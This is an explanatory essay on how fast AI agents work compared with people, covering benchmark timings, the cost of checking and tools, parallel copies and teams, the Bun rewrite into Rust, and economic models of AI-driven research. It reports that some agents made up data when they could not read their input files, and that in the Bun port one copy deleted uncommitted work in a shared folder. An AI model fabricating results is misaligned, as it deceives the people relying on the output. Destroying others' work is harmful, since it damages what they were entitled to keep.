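Even the undisputed part of the estimate is weak evidence of how fast people think. A mathematician might work for a year to find out whether a conjecture is true or false, and the answer contains only one bit of information. By the estimate's method, a model that writes 50 tokens per second produces about 190 bits per second, 19 times as much as the typist. The table shows the same ratio because both calculations measure only the amount of text.

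### Time horizons and elapsed time

Timing whole tasks is a way to compare AI and human speed without defining a unit of thought. The measured time runs from the instruction to the finished result and includes any hidden reasoning, mistakes and waiting.

The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. It uses human time to measure the difficulty of tasks, not the speed of the model. A model with a time horizon of eight hours might finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes or in two days. *ADEPTS* (2025) also uses human time to divide tasks into tiers, from less than a minute of work to more than a week, so that developers can compare agents on one scale.

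Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an agent. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, only 11% of the tasks that people rated as easy were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. Agents needed more steps for tasks that take people longer, but their success depended less on human time than it does in software engineering.

### Agents and people on the same work

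AI agents used to be very slow at operating a desktop. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found that agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few. Calls to the model for planning and checking took most of the time, and even the best agents used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 90 seconds per task on 50 tasks from the same benchmark and scored 90.8%. Agents are probably no longer slower than people on these tasks, although Aggarwal and colleagues did not time people and the two studies used different setups. On the longer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, Astra took about 15 minutes on average and scored 75%.

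*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four agents with freelancers who had relevant experience on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. Three people did each task. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. One reason is that the agents wrote programs for almost everything, while people mostly worked by hand in ordinary applications.

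The agents' work was worse, however. Some made up data when they could not read the files they were given. People often did more than the task required. Two of the three people who designed a website made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, which none of the agents did.

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) covered many more occupations in *Joules-to-GDP*. They ran the open model GLM 5.2 on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations and compared its times with those recorded for experts. Where its result was at least as good as that of an expert who used AI, it took about 84% less time, making it roughly six times as fast. But it matched these experts only about half as often as experts who worked without AI. Another AI model judged the results, and its verdicts agreed with those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons.

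In both studies, the agents' advantage was smaller than the table of typing speeds suggests. Agents spend part of their time on reasoning, mistakes and tools, and the experts in the second comparison also had help from AI.

Models' own estimates also suggest a moderate speed advantage over humans. *AgentTime* (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol to estimate how long tasks would take them and a skilled human. Fable's estimates were about four times as long for the human as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The estimated advantage grew from none on short tasks to roughly tenfold on long ones. These predictions are weaker evidence than measured times.

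### The cost of failures and checking

The factors of six and 8.5 apply only to successful work, but agents also spend time on attempts that fail. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analysing biological images, very poor runs took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that scored at least half the possible points.

Somebody also has to check the result and do the task again if it is not good enough. *GDPval* (2025), the benchmark from which Zeinali and colleagues took their tasks, includes this in its estimates. In one scenario, an expert reviews the model's work, lets it try again if necessary and finally does the task without it. If the model gets only one attempt, the expected time is

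m + r + (1 − p) × h

where m is the model's time, r the time for the review, p the probability that the work is good enough and h the time the expert needs alone. Suppose the expert needs two hours, the model takes 14 minutes and the review takes 20. If half the results are good enough, the expected time is 94 minutes, so a model that is 8.5 times as fast as the expert speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.3. Even a model that finished instantly would raise this to only 1.5. With a success rate of 90% and the original 14 minutes, the factor would be 2.6.

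*GDPval* found that models could save experts time in all the scenarios it analysed. But Wang and colleagues found that freelancers saved time only when they used AI for parts of their usual process, which made them 24.3% more efficient. Those who let AI do the work automatically were 17.7% slower, mainly because they had to check and correct its output.

### Waiting for tools

An agent often has to wait for programs to run, websites to load or people to reply. Faster text generation does not shorten these waits:

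task time = tokens / tokens per second + waiting time

Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens, one after another, and 20 minutes of waiting for tools.

| Tokens per second | Writing (minutes) | Waiting (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3 | 20 | 53.3 | 1 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 20 | 36.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 20 | 21.7 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 20.2 | 2.6 |

Raising the agent's writing speed 20-fold, from 50 to 1,000 tokens per second, lets it finish the task only 2.5 times as fast. No writing speed could raise that above 2.7 times, because the time spent waiting stays the same. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a person needs four hours for the task, the agent is 4.5 times as fast as the person at 50 tokens per second and 11 times as fast at 1,000.

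Adding chips can have a similarly small effect on the speed of real tasks. When Zeinali and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.6-27B on eight H100s instead of one, the average task took 22% less time but used more than three times as much energy. The measured time includes tool use and waiting as well as text generation.

Faster tools would help more in the example above, but agents have to be able to use them. A typical system for controlling a desktop takes 2 to 3 seconds to perform an action and return a new screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, but found that the change could make agents slower overall, because the screenshot sometimes arrived before the application had responded. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" window that didn't appear until a later screenshot, 5.8 seconds after the first. Astra asked for more pauses and took more turns, which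 offset the time saved. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that training had not prepared the models for desktops that respond at different speeds.

Agents can do useful work during some of the waiting time. Gwern suggests that a model can work on the most likely answers while a user thinks about a question. As with speculative decoding, this helps only if the guesses are good. If the agent in the example instead had to wait a day for a laboratory test result, raising its speed from 50 to 1,000 tokens per second would shorten the whole task by only about 2%.

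## Using many copies in place of one fast system

A company that cannot make a model a thousand times faster can run a thousand copies of it at ordinary speed. Copies are cheaper, because chips generate far more text in total when they process many answers at once. Whether the copies can replace the faster system depends on how much of the task has to be done in sequence.

If a project would take one system 1,000 days, a system a thousand times as fast would finish it in a day. A thousand copies at ordinary speed would need at least a day and, by Brent's bound, at most a day plus the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. If that chain takes an hour, the copies finish almost as soon as the fast system. If it takes 100 days, even a million copies need at least 100 days. The fast system never takes longer than the thousand copies, because it can do their parts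 one after another in the same time.

Copies of a system can divide a task into parts, or each can attempt the whole task so that someone can pick the best result. Separate attempts give a better result but do not reduce the number of steps that each attempt must run in sequence.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

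1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success, and 100 give 99.4%. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so real gains can be smaller. If a model cannot solve a problem at all, further attempts do not help.

Repeated sampling also requires a way to recognise correct attempts. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and a checker accepts all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 10 that are correct and about 50 that are wrong, so about one in six accepted results is correct. More attempts do not improve this ratio. Repeated sampling therefore works best for tasks such as formal proofs, where a program can check each result reliably.

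Without a checker, the software can take a majority vote among the model's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which a vote among five answers raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 74.7%. But a vote cannot select a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

Many tasks have a score instead of a right answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, model the best of N attempts with a normal distribution. If attempts have an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, the expected best score for large N is about

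μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

The best result improves very slowly as the number of attempts grows. In an exact calculation, the best of 10 attempts is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above.

Wang and colleagues tested the use of many copies on 12 tasks, including GPU programming, formal mathematics and finding ways to attack a web browser. Agents based on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, worked for 12 hours each and could have a program score their submissions at any time. Fifty separate agents achieved 81 to 100% of the improvement that 100 did.

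Giving a single agent more time helped even less on the task where the team tested this. The average score rose from 52.0 points after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12, so an agent that ran twice as fast would probably have gained little in the same 6 hours. Two agents that shared notes raised the average by 5.4 points in 6 hours, so adding a second copy helped more on this task than doubling the speed probably would have.

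### Teams of agents

The teams in these tests had no manager or fixed roles. Each agent worked in its own environment and could post notes on a shared forum. The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The largest gain was in formalising a mathematical proof, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

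Wang and colleagues tested a single team of 100 agents on four tasks, and it did 8 to 30% worse than ten teams of ten on every one. The single team also scored lower on all four tasks with 100 agents than with 64. Wang and colleagues note that large groups, both of people and of language models, tend to settle on one solution and stop exploring others. Adding a manager to assign the work made teams of ten do worse.

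For the price of five runs of a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, teams of the small model also reached a higher best score than Sol on four of eight tasks.

Other studies are less favourable to teams. Many studies compared a team with a single answer from one model, although the team used much more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found that teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that took several samples or had a similar budget. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat a single model that could take several samples. In the study by Choi and colleagues, accuracy was 71.5% after the five models debated their answers, about three points lower than with a simple vote before the debate.

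Communication is expensive because each agent has to read the others' messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and read all messages from the previous round, the debate uses as many tokens as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With r at one half, a debate of two rounds among five agents costs as much as 20 separate answers. Among 50 agents it costs as much as 1,325, so ten times as many agents cost 66 times as much.

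Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages between agents cannot add information about the answer if all agents start with the same evidence and get no outside feedback. Messages can still help a model use its evidence better, but so can more samples. The teams with a forum may have done well because each agent tested different ideas with the scoring program, so its notes contained results that the others did not have.

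The benefit of teams also depends on the type of task:

- **Questions that combine several facts:** One agent did better than a team with the same number of reasoning tokens in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026).
- **Household tasks in a simulated home:** *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only matched the single agent's success rate of 73.9%.
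- **Programs with proofs of correctness:** In *WybeCoder* (2026), dividing the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3 considerably, but GPT-5 and two Claude models did better with a single agent working step by step.
- **Tasks that require tools:** According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that the gains from teams level off once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks.

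These studies mainly measure the quality of the result. Teams of agents can also save time, but much less than the number of agents suggests. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), working in parallel cut the median time for long computer tasks from 162 to 110 minutes, a speedup of 1.47 times. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) ran three teams with different plans and stopped when the first one finished. Running three teams was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as running one and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. *SquidAgent* (2026) notes that parallel systems often miss their expected speedup and can even be slower than a single agent.

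### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

A large programming project in May 2026 shows how much time copies can save when a job divides well. Jarred Sumner had copies of Claude translate Bun, a program he created to run and package JavaScript software, into the programming language Rust. Most of Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage memory themselves, and their mistakes caused crashes and memory leaks. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

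The original had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the port took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are automated procedures that distribute tasks among copies of the model. At most four workflows ran at once, with 16 copies each, so about 64 copies worked at the same time. The work had four main stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned this into a written guide, and copies of it worked out how long the program needs each piece of data in memory. Sumner then tested the procedure on three files.
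2. One copy translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.
3. The new code did not compile at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow grouped by package and file and divided among the copies.
4. Copies corrected the program until it passed all of Bun's tests on six combinations of operating system and processor.

The job could be split among copies because the existing code already determined what each new file had to do. A copy could translate one file without waiting for decisions about the others, and the guide kept their choices consistent. Bun's tests were written in another language, TypeScript, so they worked for both the old and new versions. On Linux, they make about 1.4 million separate checks. The copies could also use the compiler's error messages as a list of small tasks.

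The work was harder to divide where parts of the program depended on each other. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 packages, but some of them had circular dependencies, which the copies had to resolve before they could work on the compiler errors. The copies also shared a folder. One set aside unfinished changes there, another brought them back and a third deleted uncommitted work, so Sumner forbade several commands. They shared a disk too, and a single slow search could stop all reading and writing for minutes.

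The stages had to run one after another. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. By Amdahl's law, even if enough copies had finished both stages instantly, the port would have taken about eight and a half days. More copies could also have shortened the testing, but many fixes had to wait for the results of earlier test runs.

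The 64 copies wrote 690 million tokens in the 11 days before Sumner adopted the new version. At 50 tokens per second, one copy would have needed 160 days to write them. A single system would have had to write about 730 tokens per second without pause to finish in 11 days. Together, the 64 copies could have written 3,200 tokens per second, so they must have spent much of their time on other things, such as reading code or waiting, or some of them were not running.

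Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do the same work. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices. The new version had 19 known regressions (things that had worked before but no longer did), all of which the developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks almost the same in both languages but behaves differently, and the tests had missed them.

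The estimate of an engineering year is Sumner's own. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. But there is independent evidence that the port is in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun.

### The discount on parallel researchers

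Forecasts of AI progress often assume that AI systems will take over much of the research that improves them. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Research is harder to divide than the port of Bun, because there is no finished version to copy and one result often determines which experiment to do next.

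Economists usually account for this with an exponent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and A is the current level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ = 1, but only 1.41 times as fast if λ = 0.5. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

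If all researchers instead think and work twice as fast, each of them finishes every step in half the time, including those that depend on one another. Speed therefore needs no discount, provided that experiments and everything else they wait for also become faster. Under this assumption, N copies that each work s times as fast as a person have the same effect as speeding up one researcher by a factor of

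s × N^λ

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an exponent of about 0.5 for programmers. Some people debating such forecasts use 0.4 as a harsh discount. The table applies both exponents to several scenarios.

| Scenario | No discount | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies at ordinary speed | 1,000 | 32 | 16 |
| 30 copies, each 30 times as fast | 900 | 164 | 117 |
| 50 copies, each 50 times as fast | 2,500 | 354 | 239 |
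| Copies needed to match a thousandfold speedup | 1,000 | 1 million | 32 million |

The second row comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 such copies replaced each employee. The third row comes from a thought experiment about an automated AI company. In both rows, most of the discounted effect comes from speed. With an exponent of 0.5, 30 copies contribute a factor of 5.5, while their speed contributes a factor of 30.

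AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts that AI will take over all programming about three to five years later than the group's earlier models predicted for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The date is later largely because the new model predicts that AI will speed up AI research less before then.

A constant exponent may still be too optimistic for very large numbers of copies, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test several rounds of improvements. Two teams that make the same discovery also contribute no more than one team would.

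Trammell therefore proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research labour or "parallelization technology". The latter means the tools and methods for dividing work and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. If these methods improve at least as fast as the supply of research labour grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress accelerates less quickly. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

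AI systems doing research could be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. But they also share the same biases. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make copies more varied, and still thinks a technological explosion is likely after automation. Individual systems can also become more intelligent, which may matter more than their number.

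### Experiments and computing power

Researchers who think very fast still have to wait for their experiments, just as agents wait for tools. The five researchers Forethought interviewed mostly expected computing power for experiments to limit progress even with 900 times as much intellectual labour. A training experiment is a long sequence of gradient steps. More chips allow more experiments at once, but Trammell points out that shortening each one takes technological advances, such as faster chips.

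Laboratories also cannot avoid running experiments in sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Researchers have to use the results of earlier experiments to choose the next ones.

The AI Futures Project combines programming labour and computing power for experiments in a formula that economists use for inputs that only partly replace each other:

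experiments = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is computing power and L is programming labour, both discounted for diminishing returns, and α sets their relative weight. The project's median estimate for ρ (rho) is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other.

This illustration assumes that programmers and computing power both start at 1 and have equal weight. Multiplying the number of programmers alone by 100 then increases the number of experiments only 2.9-fold. Multiplying it by 10,000 gives a 6.7-fold increase, and even unlimited programmers could not give more than about an 88-fold increase. Multiplying both programmers and computing power by 100 gives a 14-fold increase.

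Nobody knows how well labour can replace computing power in practice. Cunningham and colleagues report that the only attempt to estimate this from the laboratories' spending was inconclusive. By another estimate, only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, so experiments clearly take a large share.

Several things could keep experiments from holding back progress. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments and need fewer of them. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. Training a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, took about 700 times less computation in 2026 than in 2019. If AI systems earn more money, laboratories can buy more chips. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that some algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small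 ones, so small experiments may not be enough to find or use them.

AI agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that can pick only low-hanging apples. In this model, more agents would find the easy improvements sooner but would not find the harder ones.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether progress could accelerate without any increase in human labour or computing power. Their condition is

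a × b × c > 1

where a is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%, b the percentage by which effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and c the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient. They put a at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On this scale c is about 6.5, so b has to exceed 0.15. Each additional point on the index would have to increase research effort by about 15%.

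The actual increase appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when tests had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later said that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that increase came from those 16 points, each point added

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This probably overstates the effect, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research also needs computing power. But the effect of each point has been growing, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. Two of the paper's co-authors write in METR (2026) that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

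Trammell suggests measuring the returns to more copies directly, by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This could show how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones mostly repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination raises that number. The agent teams that got worse between 64 and 100 members are early evidence that the number can be small, though the same 100 agents did better in ten separate teams.
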